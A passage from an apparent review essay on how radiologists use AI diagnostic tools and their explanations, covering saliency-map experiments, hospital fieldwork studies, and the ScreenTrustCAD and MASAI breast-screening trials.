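Broader reviews also report mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* identified 13 studies of how explanations affected performance across medicine. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two. Although this count gives small and large studies equal weight and combines very different explanations, it suggests that explanations can do harm but usually do not.

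*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* judged only eight studies, about 16 per cent of those it examined, to have a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its prediction and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further increase was not significant.

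Some favourable results come from experiments that could not have detected over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explained advice improved accuracy, but all the advice in the study was correct. When a clinician can go wrong only by rejecting good advice, anything that makes her more likely to follow advice will look like an improvement.

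### Feeling informed

Clinicians often like explanations even when their decisions do not improve. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* reviewed seven imaging studies and found that four linked explanations with greater trust. In one of them, 70 per cent of participating pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026), ten British radiologists worked out how far lung cancer had spread on three patients' scans. For each patient, they first recorded their own answer, then saw a mock AI recommendation and finally an explanation. The explanation was a heatmap for one patient, a plot of general concepts for another and a decision tree for the third. The researchers changed one recommendation for each participant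 so that there would be something to disagree with.

All ten radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt a tool with heatmaps than one that gave only a recommendation. Nine said the same of concept plots and eight of decision trees. Yet across all cases, only one radiologist changed an answer after seeing an explanation. The paper does not report how often the answers were correct, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped anyone keep a right answer or give up a wrong one.

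There are other reasons to be cautious about the enthusiasm. The test of whether explanations were useful compared the ratings with the lowest point on a five-point scale, so even a rating of two counted in favour of the explanations. The ten participants are also among the paper's authors, so even if they answered honestly, they are not a neutral sample of radiologists.

The interviews are more revealing than the ratings. The concept plots showed that the mock AI was using an oversimplified rule based on distance from the main tumour, which is the kind of flaw an explanation should expose. But participants often blamed the explanation rather than the AI's reasoning, and they ranked the concept plots last. Six preferred the heatmaps, which were easy to use but did little to explain the stage the AI had chosen. A developer who relied on such rankings might well remove the explanation that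 had revealed the fault.

Radiologists can respond much less favorably to real saliency maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists examined maps from a model for diagnosing a muscle disease. They complained that the highlighted areas were "very broad and generic" and sometimes in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust.

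*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* notes that in two studies, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, as one would hope. Whether trust rises or falls matters less than whether it falls for bad advice and stays high for good advice, which a single questionnaire at the end of a session cannot measure.

People may also be unaware of how explanations affect them. In the chest X-ray experiment, the choice between boxes and typical images affected accuracy and speed but had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn of an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand how a model works because the explanation agrees with what they already thought. Their examples are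 invented, however, and the experiments on medical images have not measured how common the illusion is.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Researchers can measure over-reliance only if they know when the advice was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show how much can depend on this in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI tool and once without. In the AI session, students had to select the features they could see and give their own diagnosis before the tool showed its answer with a confidence score and a Grad-CAM map.

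The tool raised accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent when answers were judged by the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the same 50 images, and these graders considered 23 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which was not significant. The model had learned from labels in the same public collection, so a student who copied one of its mistakes could have been marked correct if the label contained the same mistake.

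The new grades may not be better, since the three graders often disagreed before they discussed the cases. The students also saw the map together with the answer and the confidence score, so the experiment cannot isolate the map's effect. But the problem this experiment revealed also affects experiments with radiologists. Readers most need a good account when an image is uncertain, which is also when researchers have the most trouble deciding whether a reader was right to accept the advice.

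Radiologists need more than accuracy, but these experiments mostly scored the final diagnosis. They did not test whether participants could defend it to someone else, which is the fifth condition for a good account. Researchers could test this by asking each participant to justify the decision to a colleague who had seen the image but not the AI's output, then comparing participants who had received explanations with those who had received only the advice. If the explanations worked as accounts, the first group would make more claims about the patient's image that the colleague could check, and would find it harder to defend the decision when the advice was wrong.

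## AI tools in working radiology departments

A radiologist who uses an AI tool signs her report and may have to explain it to the doctor who requested the scan. In the hospitals that researchers have studied most closely, the tools' results came with little or no explanation, so staff had to work out what a mark or score meant. How thoroughly they did this varied widely, even within one hospital.

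### Three departments of one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared three departments of a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours and took notes on over 1,000 cases. The chest department used an AI tool to look for nodules (small spots that may be lung cancer) on CT scans. The breast department used another to mark possible cancers on mammograms. The children's department used a third to estimate bone age, or how far a child's skeleton has developed, from an X-ray of the hand.

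All three tools used neural networks, had done well in published tests, and gave results without reasons. In each department, the radiologist formed an opinion first and then looked at the AI result, which usually differed. Radiologists in all three departments were frustrated that they could not tell why, but only the chest radiologists regularly changed their conclusions because of the tool.

When the tool circled a spot that a chest radiologist had not noted, she zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether it was a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice, or a nodule, which stops abruptly. She might also change the contrast to judge how dense the spot was, or look for it on an older scan. One radiologist rejected one of three circles he had not expected and added the other two to his findings. Another quickly dismissed two circles as bits of protruding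 bone, which can look like nodules. The department came to depend on the tool's results. When they failed to load for one scan, a radiologist messaged the technician, telephoned when she got no reply, and worked on another case while she waited. She wrote the report without them, but reluctantly.

Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices". The name is a little misleading, because the radiologists examined the scan, not the tool. Following a vessel through the slices shows what a spot is, but not why the tool circled it. The radiologist who blamed the bone for the tool's mistake could not confirm this explanation, but he didn't need to, and neither did the readers who "repaired" ImageChecker's prompts.

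The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the marked area and moved on, which one of them called "blowing it off". Each read the images of more than 100 patients a day and averaged less than three minutes per case. The tool often marked scars and harmless calcium that they had already considered. One radiologist could not see why it had marked some specks of calcium and not others that looked identical.

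They also disregarded the tool when it left a worrying spot unmarked. In one case, a radiologist asked for more images because of an unmarked lesion, and a colleague who read the new images a week later judged it harmless. The tool may have been right, but nobody knew how the patient would fare in the long run. Radiologists in this department often judged lesions harmless after further images, so a tool that never marked anything would often have looked right too.

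In the children's department, radiologists compared the hand X-ray with a textbook's standard images, one for each year of age. The tool entered far more precise results, such as "11 years 8 months", straight into the draft report. One radiologist said that if somebody asked how she knew this, she would have to say that she didn't really know. The result therefore failed the fifth condition for a good account, because she could not reuse it in an account of her own.

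The same radiologist once put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She looked again at the same X-ray and the same textbook, found nothing to explain the difference, and kept her own answer. She and a colleague wondered whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, in which case they might have disagreed with it. A saliency map could have helped by showing which part of the image mattered to the tool. Published work showed that the tool's algorithm could produce such maps, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

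Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that how radiologists treated the results depended on how much the tool reduced their uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. A chest radiologist worries about overlooking a nodule among hundreds of similar white spots, so a second search helps her, and a CT scan gives her plenty of material for checking the result. A breast radiologist has more trouble deciding whether a spot she has already seen is cancer, and an unexplained mark does not help with that. The departments differed in all these ways at once, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. The chest radiologists' careful checks gave them reasons they could defend, but the researchers did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the checks improved their diagnoses.

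### Scars, symptoms and earlier images

Radiologists also judge a mark by what they know about the patient. *Invisible to Machines* (Anichini, Natali and Cabitza, 2024) reports research on this from 2019 and 2020, covering two tools distributed by a French start-up. The researchers spent about 20 hours observing three trainee doctors who used a chest X-ray tool, and interviewed five radiologists who used a mammography tool. The evidence on mammography is therefore self-reported.

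The chest tool's developers had designed it mainly to find tuberculosis in India, where the disease is common. It could label an X-ray as tuberculosis if it detected certain cavities in the lungs. A trainee who saw this label explained that other diseases cause similar cavities. He would suspect tuberculosis if the patient was coughing and came from a place where the disease is widespread. But he ruled it out in this case because of the patient's history and the emergency doctor's notes, which mentioned pneumonia.

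In another case, the trainee and the tool agreed for different reasons. The patient's lungs looked very large, which can be a sign of emphysema, a disease that damages the air sacs. The tool classified the X-ray as normal. The trainee did too, but only after considering the patient's age and build, because a tall, thin person can have large lungs and be healthy. If a colleague had asked about the lungs, the trainee could have explained why they were normal for this patient. She could not have learned from the word "normal" on the screen whether the tool had taken their size into account.

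The mammography tool gave each examination a score of up to 10 for how suspicious it was. It often gave a 9 or 10 to women with a scar from an earlier breast operation, because the scar looked like a tumour. A radiologist who knew about the operation could dismiss the score, and a colleague could check the reason in the patient's records. Radiologists also used earlier images, family history, and what they felt when examining the breast, none of which the tool had.

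Developers could add some of this information, such as age and family history, and one radiologist wanted them to. Decisions about what to leave out of a report would be harder to automate. One radiologist left out some tiny nodules because he thought they were harmless and feared that the doctor receiving the report would order unnecessary treatment. This is recipient design, which depends on knowing what the recipient is likely to do with the information.

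### When the tool marks nothing

Users of the mammography tool sometimes trusted its marks more than their own suspicions. One said she sometimes wanted an extra image because of a slight asymmetry between the breasts, but felt she could skip it if the tool had marked nothing. She also told a patient that the AI had found no high probability of cancer, so they could just keep an eye on her, and she found this reassuring. By contrast, the breast radiologists at Urbanside refused to forgo a biopsy just because there was no mark.

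According to Anichini and colleagues, radiologists regarded their intuition as subjective and the tool as more objective. One described a feeling that something "doesn't match", which she could not always explain. A score is much easier to report than a feeling, so it may prevail even when it is no better as evidence. The interviews do not show whether any of the skipped images would have revealed a cancer, and many would probably have been unnecessary.

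Some radiologists guard against this influence by reading the image first. Trainees who used the chest tool sometimes closed its window so that they would not see the red or green label too early. Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study of chest X-ray diagnosis, described reading the film, forming an opinion, consulting the AI and then returning to the film. One said that if the tool flagged the same area she had, "then we're done", and that she investigated if it flagged a different one. This lets radiologists concentrate on disagreements, but nothing prompts them to look again when they and the tool make the same mistake.

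### A tutor explains the platform

None of these tools could answer questions, but people can answer for them. Mlynář and colleagues (2024), in *Making sense of radiomics*, recorded this at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. Radiomics uses software to measure features of a medical image, such as brightness, texture and shape, and to predict an outcome from them. In 13 one-hour sessions, 27 doctors and radiology technicians, usually in pairs, learned to use a radiomics platform called QuantImage. They had to choose the features that would best predict whether patients had a particular complication of lung cancer. The platform then trained a model on those features and reported its sensitivity and specificity. A tutor, whom the paper calls Stephen, sat behind them.

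In one session, two participants, Paul and Carl, trained a model on all the features, and it scored 0.7 on both measures. They then selected a smaller set of features and clicked "train and test". Carl complained that the platform was slow. While they waited, Paul recalled the earlier scores so they could compare the two models. Carl then asked Stephen whether the platform kept the previous model.

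Stephen did not answer this question directly. He realised that they had forgotten to save their selection as a new "collection", so the platform was training on all the features again. They saved the selection as "test 2" and tried once more. This time the platform was faster, which they took as confirmation that it was using the smaller set.

All three contributed to the explanation. Carl noticed the delay, Paul supplied the figures for comparison, and Stephen connected the delay with the missing step. The progress indicator alone was no more informative than the progress bar in Dourish and Button's example of copying files. To repair the misunderstanding, Stephen had to recognise that Carl's problem was different from the one Carl had asked about. The designers later added a warning for users who try to train a model without saving their selection. The warning helps with a mistake the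 designers have already seen, but a tutor can also deal with new ones.

The platform displays the features in a heatmap, and users also needed an explanation of its colours, red and blue, which show how the features are related to the outcome. One pair was puzzled that they were supposed to build a model from data with "a lot of red", apparently because they took red as a warning. Stephen explained that the colours meant something else. Clinicians who see a saliency map for the first time could easily make a similar mistake.

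These were teaching sessions, with no patient waiting for a result. A radiologist on a night shift is unlikely to have a tutor with her and may have to rely on earlier teaching. In *Instructing the Elusive*, Mlynar, Borràs Ferrís and colleagues describe newer recordings of QuantImage lessons, in which teachers use the introduction to prepare students for what will matter later. The students draw on those explanations as they work through the software's steps.

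### Adapting a tool to the clinic

Software designers can do some of the explaining in advance, but they need to know who will use the tool and for what. *It depends* (Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) explored this with 13 radiologists from seven hospitals and clinics in Denmark and Kenya, using three versions of a chest X-ray tool. Radiologists began their answers with the words of the title when the researchers asked which findings the tool should detect.

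A radiologist at a busy Kenyan hospital wanted the AI tool to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue. This would help if 100 were waiting, but hardly matter if only five were. At a Danish imaging clinic, where a patient might not return for years, a radiologist was more interested in a second check for missed tumours.

Senior radiologists read a chest X-ray in a minute or two and did not want to review obvious findings, while a trainee was happy to have more information to sort through. One senior radiologist suggested that the tool should read the draft report and point out only what was missing from it. That would be a simple form of recipient design, because it would leave out what the radiologist already knew.

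A collapsed lung can be life-threatening, but one radiologist pointed out that it may not be urgent if the doctors already know about it and the collapse is smaller than it was a week ago. The prototype had no patient histories, so it could not make this distinction.

The researchers also let radiologists adjust the threshold for reporting a finding. The tool calculates a score for each possible finding and reports only those above the threshold, so a lower threshold catches more real problems but produces more false alarms. Radiologists would accept more false alarms for a collapsed lung, which might need immediate treatment, than for scarring of the lungs. One considered lowering the threshold on Fridays, because few doctors would be available to read urgent scans over the weekend. But the radiologists found it hard to imagine what a particular setting would mean in practice, even when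 the prototype estimated the number of false alarms. One wanted to try a setting on real cases and see what the tool missed, which amounts to building a system biography.

Radiologists chose different forms of explanation for different findings. One preferred a box around a fracture because a heatmap made it blurry, but thought a heatmap made sense for a collapsed lung, which covers a larger area. Radiologists in Denmark and Kenya also used "infiltration" and "consolidation", two terms for abnormal areas in the lung, in different ways, so the same label could mislead a reader in one of the countries.

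Zając and colleagues recommend letting users choose the tool's functions, findings, thresholds and explanations. Users would then do part of the recipient design themselves, but this could make accounts between colleagues harder to follow. If the tool gave a spot a score of 0.4, it would report the spot to a radiologist who had set the threshold at 0.3, but not to one who had set it at 0.5. "The tool found nothing" would mean little to a colleague who did not know the setting. The study used prototypes, so it shows what radiologists expected to find useful, not how they would use such settings over months of routine work.

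### Who explains, and how long it takes

In all these places, people did most of the explaining. The tool produced a mark, a label or a number, and the radiologist worked out what it referred to, related it to the patient and put the result into words another doctor could use. When she did this well, she met the first, second and fifth conditions for a good account. By signing the report, she also provided backing for her own conclusion, though not for the tool's output as such. Repair was the hardest condition to meet because it required someone who knew the tool, as Stephen did. When the children's radiologists at Urbanside asked one another what the bone-age tool was relying on, none of them could answer.

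This work takes time that hospitals may not have planned for. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are unsure, but the tools at Urbanside gave one on every case. Lebovitz and colleagues found that this made even simple cases take longer, though they did not report how many minutes the checks added. They warn that managers who buy a tool to save time may pressure radiologists to skip the checks that make its results usable.

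Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed a chest CT tool in a Brisbane hospital from a year before its introduction to a year after. They counted the barriers and helpful factors mentioned in their 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers. Barriers outnumbered helpful factors by about three to one beforehand, four to one during the eight-week introduction, and two and a half to one a year later. By then some staff used the tool as a safety check, while others complained about inaccurate results, too much information and poor connections with other software. More detailed explanations would not necessarily fix these problems.

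In a much larger study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) analysed 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists at an American health system had read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The AI tool moved suspicious scans to the front of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heatmap over the possible clot. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours after the health system adopted the tool. For patients with a clot, it rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, which the researchers attribute to longer review. These times presumably include a lot of waiting, so they do not show how long radiologists spent on the alerts.

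The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, but the total number of scans rose by only 16 per cent. Most of the increase per radiologist must therefore have come from fewer radiologists sharing the scans, rather than from the same people working faster.

Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the tool reported in the first year and 12 per cent by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists had learned when the tool was reliable or had become more willing to defer to it. They also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91 per cent of the reported clots, compared with 81 per cent for those who rarely did so and for those who did so for nearly half of alerts. The researchers suggest that those who rarely moved the cursor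 over alerts bypassed the tool, while those who did so for nearly half checked it carefully. If so, two radiologists with the same rate of agreement could differ greatly in how well they could explain a rejected alert to a colleague.

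## AI as one of two readers of a mammogram

In the departments described so far, a radiologist who disagreed with an AI tool could ignore it. Two large trials in Swedish breast screening gave AI a bigger role. In ScreenTrustCAD, a mammogram flagged by the AI went to a meeting of radiologists even when both human readers had found nothing wrong. In MASAI, the AI's score determined whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram. The AI systems in both trials marked suspicious places and gave scores without giving reasons.

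### Three readers and a meeting

The ScreenTrustCAD study included 55,581 women and ran at the Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022 (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the other's decision, while an AI system from the company Lunit analysed it in the background. The system scored how abnormal each image looked and flagged the examination if any image scored 53.4 or higher. If either radiologist or the AI flagged an examination, two radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman.

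At the discussion, participants could see the AI's score for the whole examination, an outline around each suspicious area, and a separate score for that area. The researchers had held a workshop to explain what the scores and outlines meant. But the display did not show what had raised a score, and nobody in the room could explain it on the AI's behalf. The hospital chose participants by availability, so the radiologist who had flagged a case might also be absent and unable to argue for the flag.

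Since every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. Flags from the two radiologists led to 1,629 recalls and 250 detected cancers. Flags from the AI and the first radiologist led to 1,556 recalls and 261 detected cancers. The AI and one radiologist sent 21 per cent more women to the discussion than two radiologists did, but 4 per cent fewer were recalled after it.

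### How the meetings treated each flag

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2025, groups the flagged women by who had flagged them. It covers 590 fewer women than the trial, so its totals are lower.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled per 1,000 flagged | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
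|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 46 | 10 | 22% |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 142 | 5 | 3% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 386 | 97 | 25% |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 572 | 14 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 826 | 283 | 34% |

The meetings were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as a woman flagged by only the AI. Yet they found half as many cancers per 1,000 flags from one radiologist as from the AI. Even women flagged by both radiologists rarely had cancer if the AI had not flagged them.

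In the table, among women already flagged by one radiologist, recalls were about 245 per 1,000 higher when the AI also flagged them and about 430 per 1,000 higher when the second radiologist did. The AI's flag therefore seems to have influenced recall a little over half as much as a second radiologist's. This comparison is rough, because the groups contain different mammograms and some were probably more suspicious than others.

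### Why the meetings recalled so few AI-only cases

The counts give no reason to think that radiologists flagged too freely and that their flags therefore deserved less trust than the AI's. The average radiologist flagged about 2,360 women and the AI about 3,000. After the meetings, about 77 cancers were found for every 1,000 of the radiologist's flags and about 72 for every 1,000 of the AI's. (For the radiologist averages, a woman flagged by both radiologists is counted twice, and the total is divided by two.) Recalls based only on human flags found few cancers because the AI had flagged 217 of the 235 cancers in the analysis, which left only 18 for the radiologists to find without it.

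The AI found 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed. The meetings recalled 86 women to find these 19, compared with 623 to find the radiologists' 18.

This may be a bias against the AI. But a meeting that recalls only the clearest cases will find cancer in a large share of them, whoever flagged them, so the 22 per cent figure does not show that the AI-only cases the meetings dismissed were just as likely to be cancer. If few of the 1,800 women in those dismissed cases turned out to have cancer, the meetings were right to be strict with the AI, and the more doubtful decisions were the hundreds of recalls based on colleagues' flags. Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow up the women to find out.

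In their 2023 paper, the researchers themselves suspect that the meetings discounted the AI, because knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious "nudged" the radiologists towards a negative decision. That could be reasonable, since two experienced colleagues finding nothing is evidence that the breast is healthy. By contrast, when one radiologist had flagged a woman, only one colleague had disagreed. The meetings also considered the woman's medical history, which may have supported some of the radiologists' suspicions.

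For *‘Humans think outside the pixels’*, Engström and Viberg Johansson (2024) interviewed seven radiologists at the hospital. The radiologists were generally positive about AI and comfortable with its occasional mistakes, but preferred to use it as a complementary reader rather than an independent one. This fits how the meetings treated the AI's flags.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes another explanation from the 2025 analysis, that the meetings may have recalled fewer AI-only cases because the signs on those mammograms were "less obvious for a radiologist" rather than because anyone mistrusted the AI. One of the AI-only cancers measured 6 millimetres and had a score of 54, barely above the threshold. Another measured 9 millimetres and had already spread to a lymph node.

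These subtle signs may have been harder to act on because the AI could not give reasons for its flags. In all 19 of the AI-only cancers, the AI had marked the right place, so the radiologists knew where to look. If they could see a spiky margin there, they had a reason for recall that any colleague would accept. If they saw only ordinary tissue, a human reader who had flagged it could have explained what worried her, or a radiologist at the meeting could have guessed, having learned to look for the same things. With only the AI's flag, radiologists who must account for their recalls had good reason to avoid recalling a woman, because they could not have told her, or the doctor who examined her next, what was wrong with the image.

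The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the meetings never reviewed the same mammogram with a different kind of flag. Researchers could show several meetings cases that only the AI had flagged, tell some that a colleague had flagged them, and give others a written description of the suspicious feature. If the description increased recalls more among women with cancer than among healthy women, the lack of an account would have been part of the problem.

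Radiologists at consensus meetings also dismiss suspicions raised by human readers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* looks back at women with interval cancers in a Swiss screening programme. In 26.1 per cent of cases, radiologists had noticed something at the previous screening and discussed it at a consensus conference. They investigated about half of these women further and found no cancer, and did no further tests on the other half. What they had noticed may not have been the later cancer, but a flag from a human reader does not guarantee that a meeting will reach the right decision.

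### What the readers in MASAI saw

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure and the results for the first 80,000 women. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

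In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score in their list of cases and again next to the images. On examinations with scores of 8 or higher, Transpara also marked suspicious areas and scored each one from 1 to 98. These marks were hidden at first, and the radiologists were instructed to finish reading the images before displaying the marks.

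The 1 per cent of examinations with the highest scores carried an extra label. The radiologists were supposed to recall women whose examinations had this label unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

The researchers hoped the scores would make radiologists less inclined to recall a woman for a doubtful shadow if her risk was low, and lead them to look harder if it was high. Unlike ImageChecker's designers, they meant the output to carry clinical significance. The radiologists knew the score for every woman who had one, including those without marks.

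### More cancers with fewer readings

Two papers report the results for all the women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers.

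| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. Radiologists sent about 4 per cent of cases in each group to a consensus meeting, although Lång and colleagues had worried that those reading alone would refer more.

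The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The trial showed, as intended, that AI does not increase them by more than 20 per cent, but it did not show that AI reduces them. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) quotes the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who treats the 12 per cent reduction as an established benefit. He also points out that the trial tested only one AI system, with one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

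The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, but researchers still count them as successes when calculating sensitivity. Reassuringly, there was no increase in the least aggressive type of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, as expected when cancers are found early.

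### The case for accuracy alone

Some medical ethicists argue that a well-tested tool needs to be accurate but does not need to explain its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed a plausible theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Doctors' own judgements can also be hard to explain. On this view, a hospital puts its patients at risk if it rejects a more accurate tool because the tool gives no reasons.

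MASAI adds strong evidence that ImageChecker's errors mattered more than its failure to give reasons. The trial's radiologists worked with scores and marks that came without reasons, as ImageChecker's readers had, but Transpara was far more selective. It marked no more than about 30 per cent of examinations, whereas ImageChecker put at least one false mark on the films of most healthy women.

Accuracy may be the only account anyone needs when deciding how many people should read a mammogram. Among the first 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, screening found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms. A manager who has to explain why only one radiologist read these women's mammograms can quote that figure without knowing why the AI gave any particular mammogram a low score. The figure leaves out cancers that the single reader missed, but the final results on interval cancers show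 no sign of overall harm.

The case is also fairly strong for the examinations with the highest scores. Among the first 80,000 women, 490 had the extra label, and at least 136 of them had cancer. If the hospital had recalled all 490 automatically, at least 28 per cent of the women recalled would have had cancer, slightly more than the 25 per cent among women whom radiologists recalled in the group without AI.

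But the radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490, and 72 per cent of these had cancer. Despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false positives, they spared 301 women further tests. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should make the final decision. A complete assessment would require knowing how many of the 301 later developed cancer. Still, an accurate score combined with a radiologist's judgement of the individual image seems to have worked much better than the score would have alone.

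### Replies to the accuracy argument

One reply is that a tool does not have a single accuracy that holds everywhere. Procter and colleagues warn that a system designed for one group of clinicians may not work as well in a new clinical setting. Studies of AI in breast screening bear this out to some extent:

- **Type of cancer.** In MASAI, AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ. It also found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram, though this difference could be due to chance.
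- **Place.** *AuntMinnie's AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* describes an American study in which an AI system would have almost doubled the recall rate compared with radiologists. In Stockholm, the researchers set the threshold using old mammograms and still detected more cancers than they had aimed for. They concluded that hospitals might need to recalibrate the system repeatedly.
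- **Time.** In the first report on MASAI, AI-supported screening found 20 per cent more cancers than double reading. The women who joined after that report account for 94 cancers with AI and 59 without, a difference of nearly 60 per cent. Chance may explain much of the change, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had also learned to work with the AI and trusted it more.

These differences are good reasons to test a tool locally and keep testing it. They are weaker reasons to demand an explanation for every mammogram, because a table of errors by type of cancer would show a radiologist that the tool misses lobular cancers, but a saliency map would not. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated versions of the software on them, which could show whether an update had made the tool better or worse.

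Procter and colleagues also reply that clinicians need material for their own accounts, however accurate the tool is. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. The trials suggest that this need depends on what the radiologist can see for herself. Hernström and colleagues show a mammogram on which Transpara had circled a small spiky mass and given it a score of 84. The radiologists recalled the woman, who had a 5-millimetre cancer. The circle, like the box around a broken rib in the chest X-ray experiment, showed the radiologists where to find a reason they could give to others.

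The AI-only cases in Stockholm are harder. The radiologists at the meetings knew of 1,886 women whom only the AI had flagged, and found cancer in 19 of them. Unless they missed many cancers, recalling all 1,886 would have meant further tests for well over a thousand healthy women. They could not use the AI's overall accuracy to decide which few to recall. A higher score might have helped, but beyond that they needed to know what was suspicious about a particular breast.

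The evidence therefore supports the accuracy argument for adopting a tool and reducing double reading. The fieldwork on screening gives good reason to think that radiologists need something they can describe and defend when they recall an individual woman. Neither trial shows that an explanation from the AI would meet this need, or that more women with cancer would be recalled if it did.

### From the trial to the clinic

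The Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in June 2023. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the recall rate has since fallen by 26 per cent and cancer detection has risen by 12.2 per cent. These figures compare the hospital with its own past, so other changes may have contributed. Radiologists no longer work evenings and weekends to clear the backlog. Karin Dembrower, the department's head physician and first author of the trial's report, says the radiologist still makes the decisions. Screening services in Copenhagen and the Swedish region of Värmland have also introduced AI.

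Evaluations of AI readers increasingly include the human decision that follows an AI flag. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, did this for 50,000 women from two British screening centres, where disagreements between the readers went to arbitration.

Interest in Stockholm is now turning to AI as the only initial reader. In the trial, flags from the AI would have led to the detection of 246 cancers, with about half as many recalls as flags from two radiologists. But a radiologist had also flagged 227 of those 246 cancers, and the radiologists at the meetings knew this when they made their decisions. If the AI read alone, they would have no colleague's opinion on any case. They might then dismiss more of the cancers, or take the AI's flags more seriously because nobody had already called the images normal.

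## Language models that state reasons and answer questions

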